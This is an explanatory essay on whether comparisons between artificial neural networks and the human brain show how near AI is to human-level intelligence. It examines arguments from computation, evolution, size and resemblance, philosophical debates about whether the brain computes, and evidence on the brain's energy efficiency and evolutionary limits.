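# Does comparing AI with the brain show how close it is to human-level intelligence?

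## What is being claimed when AI is compared with the brain?

The comparison between artificial intelligence (AI) and the human brain is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of such devices could carry out simple calculations. Two years later, the mathematician John von Neumann outlined the architecture of the modern digital computer in 49 pages that cited only their work, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*. In 1958 the US Navy unveiled the perceptron, a machine that could learn, and The New York Times called it an electronic "brain".

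People now compare AI with the brain mainly to argue about how far AI has come and how far it can go. Some argue that the brain is a kind of machine, so other machines will soon match it. Others argue that the brain is so intricate, and took so long to evolve, that current AI must be far behind it.

### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. It receives them mostly through branching extensions called dendrites and sends them along a fibre called the axon. When the voltage across the cell's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical spike down the axon to its tips. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals into a narrow gap, and these chemicals raise or lower the voltage of the neuron on the other side. This junction between neurons is called a synapse. Synapses differ in how strongly they affect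 the receiving neuron, and their strength changes with use. Much of the brain's learning happens through these changes.

The same three figures appear in almost every comparison of the brain with machines. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. It has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, according to estimates that Carlsmith (2020) collected for the funder Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* It runs on about 20 watts (Wang, 2026, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*), roughly what two LED bulbs draw.

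The commonly cited count of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced it to a 2009 study of four men's brains and calculated that such a small sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women's brains, using the same technique, suggests an average between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference. This uncertainty hardly matters for comparisons with machines, because the synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten.

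### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units. In a typical design, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of the connections, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the total and passes a number on. The connection strengths, called weights, correspond loosely to the strengths of synapses. Any adjustable number in the network is a parameter, and most parameters are weights. The units exist only as arithmetic on a chip, and in Quanta Magazine the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio calls them "caricatures of biological neurons".

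A network's weights are set through training rather than by hand. As Agoston (2024) describes in *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain*, the usual procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network's outputs agree with the correct answers. Language models train by guessing missing pieces of text. Chatbots like ChatGPT learn to guess the next token, a unit of text that is on average somewhat shorter than a word. Running the network on new material once training has fixed the weights is called inference.

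Training a network takes far more computation than running it once. Engineers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, and they rate hardware by how many it can do in a second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that recognises images. It needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, and its training took about 10^19, a billion times as many. Training takes so much more because it involves running the network over and over. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch, played about five million games against itself during training.

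A brain has no clean division between training and use, because its synapses keep changing while it works. Researchers also disagree about what counts as the brain's training. It could be one lifetime of learning, or it could also include the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that came before.

### What "human-level" means

Human-level AI, also known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. In an interview transcript on the site Versolexis, Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, uses a slightly stricter definition that requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. By either definition, a program that excels only at one thing, such as chess, does not qualify, no matter how much better it is than the best human player.

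Carlsmith defines a task by its inputs and outputs. One example is reading a description of a hard software problem and writing working code for it within an hour. Another is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and producing, within a week, a review as good as the average referee's. The definition does not depend on how the system produces the output or whether it is conscious, so a machine could in principle reach human level while having very little in common with a brain. Anyone who judges AI by comparing it with the brain therefore needs to explain why similarity to the brain is relevant to performance.

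### Four arguments from the brain

The argument from computation is the shortest. Ilya Sutskever gave it on 6 June 2025, when he received an honorary doctorate from the University of Toronto. He had taken his own doctorate there under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and he later co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as the University of Toronto's *Ilya Sutskever, a leader in AI and its responsible development* relates. AI would one day do everything that people can do, he told the graduates, and the reason was that "the brain is a biological computer", so why should a digital one not do the same things? Shimabukuro (2025) prints the passage, which Sutskever himself offered as a one-sentence summary. With the unspoken step filled in, it runs:

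1. The brain is a biological computer.
2. Whatever one computer can do, another can do as well, given the right program and enough speed and memory.
3. Therefore a digital computer can do whatever the brain does.

Some philosophers and scientists reject the opening premise, and deny that the brain computes in any sense that would carry the argument.

The argument from evolution usually leads the other way:

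1. Evolution has refined the brain for hundreds of millions of years.
2. A cruder design cannot come near the abilities of one with so long a history of refinement.
3. Artificial neural networks are crude beside the brain.
4. Therefore AI is far behind.

Both factual premises are easy to find in print. *Making BREAD*, a 2019 paper on designing AI after biological models, claims that evolution has optimised brains to represent the world efficiently on a small energy budget. On the crudeness of the networks, the science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that McCulloch and Pitts's picture of the nervous system was "complete rubbish". In *AI versus the human brain*, Stone (2024) responds to exaggerated talk about AI's future by pointing out that AI systems are not yet anything like human brains. People tend not to state the middle step, which is that long refinement has given brains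 a lead that cruder designs cannot close.

Evolution can also be used to argue for optimism. In *AI and the Human Brain*, Hurt suggests that evolution found the best way to create intelligence and that AI developers are now rediscovering it, which would explain why the programs that borrow most from biology have done so well. Since the premise about evolution fits equally well with AI being far from human-level intelligence or near it, it can't give much support to either conclusion. The two camps disagree about whether today's networks have captured the part of evolution's design that matters.

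The argument from size compares quantities:

1. The brain owes its intelligence to the number of its connections, or to the amount of computation it performs.
2. AI systems have nearly as many connections, or run on nearly as much computing power.
3. Therefore AI is close to human level.

The classic versions of this argument come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecast when computer hardware would equal the brain. In Dettmers's (2015) summary, Kurzweil expected computers to reach brain-like power by 2020, the first simple human-like systems to follow quickly, and human-level intelligence to arrive in 2030. Both men knew that hardware achieves nothing without the right software, and each gave further reasons to expect that software to arrive. Sutskever has used a related argument that starts from what a person can do in a tenth of a second.

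Carlsmith, who made the most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computing power, wrote that even if his best guesses were right, it would not follow that AI as capable as the brain was coming "anytime soon". He compared his project to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building another one nearby. The count can show that a certain number of bricks is enough, but not whether a better design would need far fewer, and the builder would still have to turn the bricks into a bridge.

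The argument from resemblance is the youngest, because it depends on recordings of brain activity and on AI models good enough to set beside them:

1. When people and AI models process the same material, the activity inside the models resembles the activity in the brain.
2. Systems with similar internal activity have similar abilities.
3. Therefore AI is close to human level.

There is real evidence for the opening premise. Ev Fedorenko, who studies language and the brain at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her team found that artificial networks and the human brain can process sentences in a similar way. In other work by the team, described in Quanta Magazine, different networks' activity resembled both one another's and the brain's. These findings concern how brains and networks represent what they take in, not how well a system performs across the whole range of human intellectual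 work. The argument needs its second premise to connect the two.

### Possible is not the same as near

These arguments have two kinds of conclusion. The argument from computation ends in a possibility claim, that a machine could in principle match human intelligence. The other three end in a proximity claim, that present AI is close to doing so or far from it.

Suppose an amateur baker's neighbour makes a superb loaf of sourdough from flour, water and salt. The amateur has the same ingredients but no recipe. Tasting a slice shows the amateur that these ingredients can make bread that good, but not whether learning to make it will take another weekend or another ten years. To find that out, the amateur would do better to taste their own bread.

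Hassabis calls the brain the only "existence proof" we have that general intelligence is possible. In mathematics, an existence proof can establish that something exists without showing how to find it. His forecast of when AGI will arrive has a different basis. In May 2026 he said that AGI could arrive in four years or even sooner, and Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributed this to his growing confidence in the technical approach that the industry has found. Facts about brains will not settle whether that confidence is right.

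Sutskever's speech also contains both kinds of claim. His line about the brain being a biological computer supports "can". His further claim, "will", also assumes that people will keep trying and will find the method. He was openly unsure about timing. *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*, in The Decoder, reports that he suggested three years, five, or perhaps ten, and called the AI of that day "so deficient". The premise that the brain is a computer gives no reason to expect human-level AI in three years rather than ten or a hundred, so it doesn't show that human-level AI is imminent.

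If no machine could ever match the brain, then no present machine could be close to doing so. But showing that a machine could match the brain would not show how close present machines are.

### What makes an argument from analogy strong

In three of the four arguments, the evidence for AI's abilities is its similarity to the brain. The pessimistic argument from evolution instead uses a difference from the brain as evidence that AI lacks ability. Paul Bartha describes the structure of such reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013): one thing resembles another in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the other has that feature too, or something like it. Here the first thing is the brain, the second is an AI system, and the further feature is human-level ability.

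An argument with this structure can still be weak. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that some have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think them inhabited. These similarities were real, but we can now see that most had little to do with life. Adding a similarity can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which might raise hopes of life on Mars. Antarctica is more like the cold Mars of today than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, but the case for life is better for ancient Mars because cold makes life less likely.

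The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that an analogy supports its conclusion only under certain conditions, two of which matter here. The shared features must stand in a causal relation to the feature that the argument carries over, and the two things must not be known to differ in anything essential to that relation. Bartha finds the demand for known causes too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell, and inferred that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted electricity. He knew of no cause that tied the twelve to the thirteenth, and his inference was still a reasonable one. (He also wrote "Let the experiment be made", which is good advice for anyone with an analogy and the means to test it.)

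Bartha's own version requires a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the shared features and the result in question. It also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference preventing it. So the shared features must be the ones that produce the result. Likewise, a difference counts against AI only if the brain's ability depends on the thing that AI lacks.

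Each of the four arguments therefore has something specific to prove. Anyone arguing from size has to show that the number of connections, or the amount of computation, is what makes people intelligent. For the argument from resemblance, the matching activity has to be part of what lets people reason and solve problems. For the argument from evolution, the refinements that networks lack have to contribute to intelligence rather than, say, to saving energy. The argument from computation needs the least support because it concludes only that a machine could match human intelligence, which is a much weaker claim than that machines are about to. Cronin (2014), writing about press coverage of AI in *It works like the brain. So?*, made the general point that a system can be like the brain in many ways, only a fraction of which will prove important.

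It is hard to know which fraction, because neuroscientists do not yet understand how the brain produces intelligence. Carlsmith spoke with more than thirty experts and was struck by how little they could say about the way the brain processes information. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

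## Is the brain a computer in the sense the argument needs?

"The brain is a computer" can mean at least three things. On the strongest reading, the brain works like a laptop, with a processor that carries out stored instructions one after another and a separate memory that holds files. On a looser reading, the brain processes information, turning signals from the senses into decisions and movements by rules that mathematics can describe. On the most modest reading, the phrase means only that a computer could simulate the brain's behaviour as accurately as a given purpose requires.

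A computer can simulate something that doesn't itself process information. Meteorologists simulate storms, but that doesn't make a storm a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* also points out that a program can model how a river or planetary system changes without that system computing anything.

### What the argument from computation needs

Sutskever argues that because the brain is a biological computer, a digital computer can do the same things. That step relies on a result by the mathematician Alan Turing. In 1936 he described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite list of instructions. He showed that one such machine, now known as a universal machine, can do the work of any other when given a description of that other machine. Modern computers are universal in this sense, within the limits of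 their time and memory.

Universal does not mean unlimited. Every Turing machine has a finite list of instructions, and a mathematician can put all such lists in order and number them. The functions that take one whole number and return another are too numerous for any numbering to cover, so most of them have no machine that computes them. Anyone who wants to show that a computer can do what a brain does therefore needs some reason to think that the brain stays within what machines can compute. The usual reason is that the brain is a physical thing and that computers can simulate physical things. Spelled out, the argument becomes:

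1. A person's intellectual work comes from physical processes in the brain and body.
2. A computer can simulate those processes as accurately as the work requires.
3. A simulation that takes in the same questions and gives equally good answers does the work equally well.
4. Therefore a computer could in principle match people at intellectual work.

This version doesn't require the brain to be a computer. Its third step would fail for some other organs, since a simulated stomach doesn't digest food. But intellectual work produces answers, and a proof is still a proof if a simulated mathematician produces it.

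The second step is a claim about physics that nobody has proved. Voltages in the brain vary smoothly, while a digital computer stores a limited number of decimal places. Small errors would grow, and the simulation would soon drift away from what a particular brain would have done. This drift hardly matters for reproducing the brain's abilities. A weather simulation can't predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year, but it can still produce realistic weather. Real synapses are also unreliable, and sometimes release no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, so it is hard to see how anyone's skill at algebra could depend on the fiftieth decimal place of a voltage.

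The arguments from size and from resemblance require more than this. They depend on measuring the brain's processing or comparing it with a network's, so they work only if the brain processes information. The laptop reading matters mostly to people who hope to copy a mind from its brain as if it were a file.

### Searle's wall

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that calling the brain a computer tells us almost nothing. Engineers can build a computer out of transistors, cogs or water pipes, and one philosopher imagined building one out of cats, mice and cheese. A voltage or a cat counts as a 1 only because somebody treats it as a 1. Searle concluded that computation depends on an observer's interpretation and that no fact of physics could settle whether an object is computing. An observer who can assign the symbols freely enough can find any program in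 any sufficiently large object. Searle said the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure.

The usual reply is that such an observer is cheating. Suppose a rock warms up in the morning sun and passes through four temperatures. Label the first and third 0 and the second and fourth 1, and the rock has "computed" 0101, the same sequence as a circuit that keeps flipping its output. But the circuit would flip from 0 to 1 at any time of day, while the rock goes from the first temperature to the second only if the sun is warming it. The philosophers David Chalmers and Jack Copeland therefore require that a genuine computer would also behave correctly in situations that never arose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

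Gualtiero Piccinini gives a stricter definition in *Physical Computation* (2018). He argues that a computing system is a mechanism, a set of organised parts with jobs to do, and that its job is to handle signals according to rules. Those rules must depend on differences within the signal, not on the material that carries it. A rock doesn't compute because it has no job, and a stomach doesn't because its job depends on particular chemicals. A calculator does compute, and on his account it can also make mistakes. If it gives 5 for 2 + 2, it has miscalculated, whereas on looser accounts it has correctly computed some other function. Maley's *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* disputes this view. But if something like Piccinini's account is right, whether the brain computes is a factual question about what its parts are for.

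If Searle is nevertheless right, "the brain is a computer" is too empty to support any conclusion, and Sutskever's one-sentence summary fails as he worded it. The version about simulation survives, because Searle accepted its main premise. He thought it obvious that a computer can simulate the brain, in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock exchange. But he denied that running a program is enough for having a mind. In his Chinese Room argument, he imagines himself carrying out the steps of a program that answers questions in Chinese, without understanding a word of the language. The argument is about understanding and doesn't limit how good the answers can be. So his objections have no bearing on whether machines can match human performance or how close they are to doing so.

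### Programs and codes

In 2022 the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued that the dispute is mostly about what "computer" means. People who deny that the brain is a computer tend to have something like a laptop in mind, and they are right that the brain is nothing like one. Computer scientists use the word for any physical machinery that can in theory compute every computable function. Richards and Lillicrap held that the brain is literally a computer by that definition.

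Romain Brette, a neuroscientist in Paris, replied that being able to compute anything "in theory" does not make something a computer. A heap of electronic components could do so if someone wired it up correctly, but it is not a computer. In *Brains as Computers*, Brette (2022) defines a computer as something people can program, meaning that it will follow whatever instructions they give it. Nobody programs a brain this way. In an excerpt from *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), Brette argues that evolution doesn't either, because the genome contains no map of the synapses and natural selection works on random changes, without a goal. The brain also can't program itself at will. A cat, for example, can learn many things but can't make itself able to play chess.

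Brette seems to have the stronger case if "computer" means what most people mean by it. But both sides are discussing whether a brain can do whatever a computer can, and the argument from computation needs a computer to be able to do whatever a brain can. If Richards and Lillicrap are right, a patient person with enough paper could work through any program, but people might also do things that no program can. If Brette is right, there are programs that a cat's brain will never run, but a computer might still be able to do what a cat does.

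Brette also denies that the brain runs algorithms, but he himself draws the key distinction between running an algorithm and being simulated by one. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how the voltage across a neuron's membrane changes. A computer can solve these equations step by step, but the neuron doesn't take those steps, just as a planet doesn't do sums to stay in orbit. Brette grants that an algorithm can simulate the Hodgkin-Huxley model, and objects only to the inference that the neuron must be running one. The argument about simulation doesn't depend on that inference.

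Brette's criticism of neural codes has more bearing on AI. Experimenters often find that a neuron's firing varies with some feature of the world, such as the direction of a sound, and say that the neuron encodes that feature. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, raised three objections. First, the number of spikes also depends on other details of the experiment, such as loudness, so a neuron might respond equally to a quiet sound on the left and a loud one straight ahead. Second, a code is informative only to someone who already knows what its symbols stand for. The brain has no such key and has to learn about the world from how its sensations change when it acts. Third, talk of codes suggests a message travelling down a line, whereas neurons affect one another in loops and the timing of each spike matters.

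*Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), one of 27 commentaries the journal published on Brette's article, argued that coding is an insufficient guide for building a system that learns to reach goals in a complex, changing world. If this is right, it matters for judging how close AI is to human-level intelligence, because an AI system might represent sentences or pictures very well and still lack something that people get from acting and seeing what happens. The argument from resemblance would also lose some force, since a match between two sets of recorded activity would reveal less about how either system works. Machines may still be able to gain what is missing, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the results of its own moves. We can find out how much present systems lack by giving them tasks that require such learning.

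### The empty brain

The psychologist Robert Epstein, in *The empty brain* (2016), rejected even the modest idea that the brain processes information. He has often asked a student to draw a dollar bill from memory and then draw another while looking at a real one. The first drawing is always much worse, although the student has seen thousands of dollar bills. Epstein takes this to show that the brain stores no picture of a bill. In his view, seeing bills has only changed the student's brain so that she can partly relive the experience.

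The drawings are evidence against a memory that works like a folder of photographs. But the student's rough sketch still has much in common with a real bill, so the change in her brain that let her draw it preserved some information about bills. Artificial neural networks store information in much the same way. Training changes the strengths of their connections, and afterwards they can describe a dollar bill without looking one up in a file. If Epstein has shown that human memory is unlike a hard disk, he has found a similarity between people and these networks rather than a difference.

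His other main example comes from baseball. In 1995, Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed that a fielder doesn't calculate where the ball will land, but keeps moving so that it appears to travel in a straight line against the background. Epstein calls this "completely free of computations, representations and algorithms". Yet a robot with a camera could follow the same rule, and its engineers would write the rule as a short program. The example shows that catching a ball takes less calculation than one might think, which is no reason to doubt that a machine could do it.

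David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, accused Epstein of confusing mathematics with metaphor. Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016) reports his argument that information has a technical meaning, the reduction of uncertainty, and that scientists can measure it in the brain. He noted that the mathematics of information helps engineers build cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical pulses for the auditory nerve. The implants also offer some support for Piccinini's kind of computation. If electronics can take over part of the ear's work, the brain must be responding there to the pattern of the signal more than to the material that produced it.

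### The history of metaphors

Epstein also argues that people have always compared the brain with the most impressive technology of their day, and that scientists may well give up the computer comparison as they gave up all the earlier ones. Matthew Cobb has developed this argument with much more history. In a passage that TÜV SÜD reproduces, he says that people in the seventeenth century compared the brain with hydraulic power and clockwork. In the nineteenth century they compared it with the telegraph and then the telephone exchange, and since the 1950s they have compared it with the computer.

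Cobb (2020) also wrote that treating the brain as a device that passively receives and processes inputs makes us forget that it is an active organ in a body with an evolutionary past. Neurons don't signal only in ones and zeros. Cobb told Quanta Magazine about a neuron in a maggot, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that signals when the body has stretched too far. It fires faster the further the maggot stretches, so its firing rate indicates the amount of stretch.

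These are good reasons to doubt that the brain works like a laptop. Some people who know the history still think the comparison with computers is more than a fashion. In The New York Times' *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, Gary Marcus observed that even the brain systems behind emotion transmit signals, integrate information and turn inputs into outputs, much as computers do. More importantly for this question, a computer can simulate the machines the brain was compared to before, such as clocks, hydraulic pumps and telephone exchanges, while a telephone exchange can't imitate a clock or a pump. If neuroscientists one day find a better model of the brain than the computer, a computer could probably simulate whatever that model describes.

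### Quantum processes

The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff replied to Sutskever in 2025 that the brain depends on quantum processes. Hameroff and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), a theory about microtubules, the tiny tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. In *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'*, Hameroff (2014) says that quantum computations in the microtubules of neurons give rise to consciousness and help to regulate the activity of membranes and synapses.

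The theory has long been outside the mainstream. Quantum states are easy to disturb, and the inside of a cell, which Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness* compares to an overcrowded dance floor, seems a bad place to keep one intact. *The quantum mind* (Musser, 2024) reports that several groups had begun to test whether quantum effects could exist in the brain at all, with early results that Musser found intriguing. Even a clear positive result would not show that these effects contribute to intelligence.

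If quantum computations did contribute to intelligence, the brain would be a quantum computer. A conventional computer can simulate a quantum computer, but the work can grow exponentially with the size of the quantum system. Simulating a brain on conventional chips might then be infeasible, and estimates of the brain's computing power that consider only neurons and synapses would be far too low. Engineers could still build quantum computers, or find a conventional method that reaches the same answers without copying the brain.

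Penrose himself takes the more radical view that the brain draws on physics no computer can simulate, partly because mathematicians seem able to see the truth of statements that a given set of formal rules cannot prove. If so, the second step of the argument from simulation is false. But nobody has shown that people can reliably solve a class of problems that no program can solve. Even if Penrose is right about the physics, that would not rule out human-level AI, because a function can be uncomputable only if it has infinitely many possible inputs, and a person reads and writes a finite amount in a lifetime. In principle, a table could list a good answer to every question short enough for anyone to read. The table would be far too large to build, so Penrose's physics could still make a practical program very hard to find.

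## Did evolution refine the brain into a highly advanced intelligence?

The argument from evolution is that today's neural networks must be far behind the brain because evolution has refined the brain for so long. This argument applies equally whether or not the brain is a computer. There is good evidence of refinement, and some parts of the nervous system work about as well as physics allows. But the argument also requires that evolution refined the brain for intelligence, and natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps animals leave descendants.

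### What natural selection favours

Animals of the same species differ, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. Animals that raise more young pass their traits to more offspring, so those traits spread over many generations. If the drawbacks of being slightly cleverer outweigh its benefits, the cleverer animals raise fewer young and cleverness becomes rarer.

Intelligence takes a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) discusses this energy use while asking whether drugs or other treatments could improve healthy people. Food was scarce for much of human prehistory, and energy that went to the brain was not available for growing, fighting infection or searching for more food. Species that need a lot of energy and little thought, such as bats that hunt in uncluttered surroundings,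 have small brains for their size.

A bigger brain also makes birth more dangerous, because the baby's head has to fit through the pelvis, and walking upright limits how wide the pelvis can be. Human brains therefore grow much of their size after birth, and in newborns they use about 60% of the body's energy. A longer childhood would leave more time for growth, but it would also increase the risk of dying before having children, which was far greater for our ancestors than it is now. Brains are also fragile, and their cells begin to die within minutes of losing oxygen.

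Selection should therefore stop enlarging the brain at the point where a little more intelligence would lose an animal as many descendants as it gained. That point could be well below the greatest intelligence that neurons can provide. The brain must still have been useful enough to justify the large amount of resources it uses. But it is useful for moving muscles, finding food and avoiding predators as well as for reasoning, so the resources it uses don't alone show how good it is at reasoning.

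### Parts that work near their physical limits

The best evidence of refinement comes from small parts of the nervous system. Light arrives in indivisible packets called photons, so no detector can respond to less than one. The rod cells we use to see in the dark respond to a single photon. In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016) used a light source that could emit single photons and found that people detected one at the surface of the eye more often than expected by chance.

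Even this ability involves a compromise. According to *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, primate eyes give up some sensitivity to single photons in exchange for a more accurate contrast signal.

Nervous systems also use energy efficiently. In *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007) recorded the voltage in light-sensing cells of four fly species under a flickering light, then calculated how many bits each cell transmitted per second and how much energy it used. In bright light, a fruit fly's cell sent about 200 bits per second and a fleshfly's more than 1,000. Information rates differed between species by a factor of five or six, but energy use differed by a factor of about 25.

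Even in complete darkness, when they had no information to transmit, the high-capacity cells used about twenty times as much energy as the fruit fly's. Niven and his colleagues compared them to a Porsche, which uses more fuel than a Honda Civic even in city traffic. A fly that doesn't need the extra capacity is better off without it, so selection tends to produce cells that are only as good as the animal's way of life requires.

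Something similar seems to happen in the brains of mammals. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* is about synapses that carry signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the cortex, its outer layer. Researchers found that the receiving side of these synapses has the properties that transmit the most information for the energy used. Saving energy may also explain why many neurons in the cortex fire so rarely, and why their synapses so often release nothing when a spike arrives. The researchers acknowledged that the efficiency of the synapses they studied could be a "happy coincidence", and suggested comparing related species to see whether it has improved as they evolved.

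*Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding* points out that whether a neural code is optimal depends on the criteria used. The findings on flies and synapses concern information per unit of energy. They give good reason to think that selection made nervous systems energy-efficient, which matters for intelligence because an efficient brain can do more on the same food. But they don't measure how well the whole brain reasons.

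### Is the whole brain near a limit?

In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), the journalist Douglas Fox surveyed research on whether physics would prevent human brains from becoming much cleverer. The most obvious improvement would be a bigger brain, but the article describes how quickly the disadvantages increase with size. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons that are farther apart, so signals have to travel farther. Thicker axons would carry them faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes the signal only about 40% faster. Wiring also takes up a growing share of the brain as it gets larger. A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, but cows are no cleverer than mice.

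Primates partly avoid this problem because their neurons hardly grow as their brains get larger. Fox reports that a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Shrinking neurons to increase intelligence also has a limit. Neurons produce electrical signals by opening and closing tiny valves called ion channels, and heat alone can make a channel open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening doesn't matter, but in an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, it can set off a spike. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false spikes per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

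Simon Laughlin, who worked on both these calculations and the flies, told Fox he doubted there was any hard limit on what brains can do, but expected diminishing returns. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth saw another sign of maturity. The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, but Roth said the circuits they use for vision, smell, navigation and memory for events have the same basic arrangement. This may mean there is little room for improvement.

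All of this applies to brains made of neurons. Heinrich Reichert, another neurobiologist, told Fox that evolution has to work with parts that have existed for half a billion years, which is like building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. Engineers can discard a design and start again with different materials. So even if no better arrangement of neurons exists, an artificial network on a silicon chip may have plenty of room to improve.

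Jacob Cannell (2022) made a bolder claim in *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong. He argued that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be, given its size, a supply of 10 watts and a lifetime of experience. His argument relies on the Landauer limit, a result in physics which implies that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. He treated a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumed that passing a bit from one tile to the next takes at least a minimum amount of energy. He multiplied this by the length of the brain's wiring and the rate at which it carries signals, and got roughly 1 watt, or about a tenth of that if the signals could be less reliable. He estimated that the synapses would need up to another watt. On these figures, the brain uses only about ten times the least energy possible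 for a machine of its size.

Cannell and two others then offered prize money for the best technical contributions to a debate about the claim, and received more than 100 detailed comments. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* gives the winners' main objections. Steven Byrnes rejected the picture of tiles, arguing that the voltage rises at practically the same time along the whole length of a short wire on a chip, so there is no chain of little copying steps that each have to release heat. Another contestant calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre, whereas Cannell's supposed minimum was about 10.

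The contest's organiser had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view, but ended up "much more skeptical" of it. He said he was judging as a layman, but the cable is a strong counterexample, because it is on sale today and loses less than a hundredth of the supposed minimum. This removes one of Cannell's main reasons for thinking that the brain is close to the best that physics allows. It doesn't show that brains are wasteful, because axons carry signals by moving charged atoms through a membrane, which is very different from sending a pulse through a copper cable.

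Two of Cannell's footnotes matter more for AI than the dispute about wires. He limited his claims about the brain's circuits to tasks that were important during our evolution, such as seeing, and agreed there was a strong case that brains are inefficient at newer tasks, such as multiplying large numbers. He also excluded the brain's "software", meaning the methods people learn for discovering theories of physics, writing programs or investing money. These exclusions cover much of the work that people expect human-level AI to do, so even if Cannell is right about everything else, his argument doesn't show how good brains are at that work.

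### Signs that the brain is not a peak

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second, and their fastest signals travel at about 100 metres per second. Computer chips are roughly a million times faster on both measures. Cannell thinks neurons' slowness saves energy, since a brain that ran a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts and would have to shed about as much heat per square centimetre of surface as a powerful chip. He may be right, but the slowness also limits which methods a brain can use. People can recognise what is in a picture in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for only a dozen or so steps in a row, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once.

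In the discussion under *Brain Efficiency*, one commenter explained what this might rule out. A computer that has to calculate the sine of an angle in two steps can only look up the answer in a huge stored table. With 200 steps, a short program can work out the answer using hardly any memory. There might likewise be a way to recognise images that takes far fewer operations in total but needs 1,000 steps in a row. The commenter thought evolution could never have produced it because a brain would take too long to run it. Cannell replied that methods which do many things at once usually use less energy once the energy for moving data is included. Neither could point to a method of thinking with many steps in a row that beats the brain's, so the argument is a reason to doubt that the brain's approach is the best one, but it doesn't prove that a better one exists.

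The human brain is also young. Neurons have existed for about 600 million years, but our ancestors' brains tripled in size within the last four million, which is less than 1% of that time. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson et al., 2024) suggests that this growth happened gradually within species rather than in jumps between them. Selection has therefore had a very long time to improve synapses and eyes, but much less to improve whatever makes a person better at mathematics than a chimpanzee. For most of the hundreds of millions of years in the argument from evolution, selection was improving abilities that we share with other animals.

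Another commenter under Cannell's post called humans "the dumbest species possible" that could still build up technology. The reasoning is that civilisation began as soon as some species was clever enough for it, and the first species to cross a threshold will probably be only just past it. Cannell agreed that, on this view, we can learn little about the limits of biology from human intelligence. This may be an exaggeration, since people lived for a very long time before they invented writing, so the threshold may depend on population and climate as well as on brains. But the view is still a plausible explanation of our success, even if the brain is nowhere near the limits of biology.

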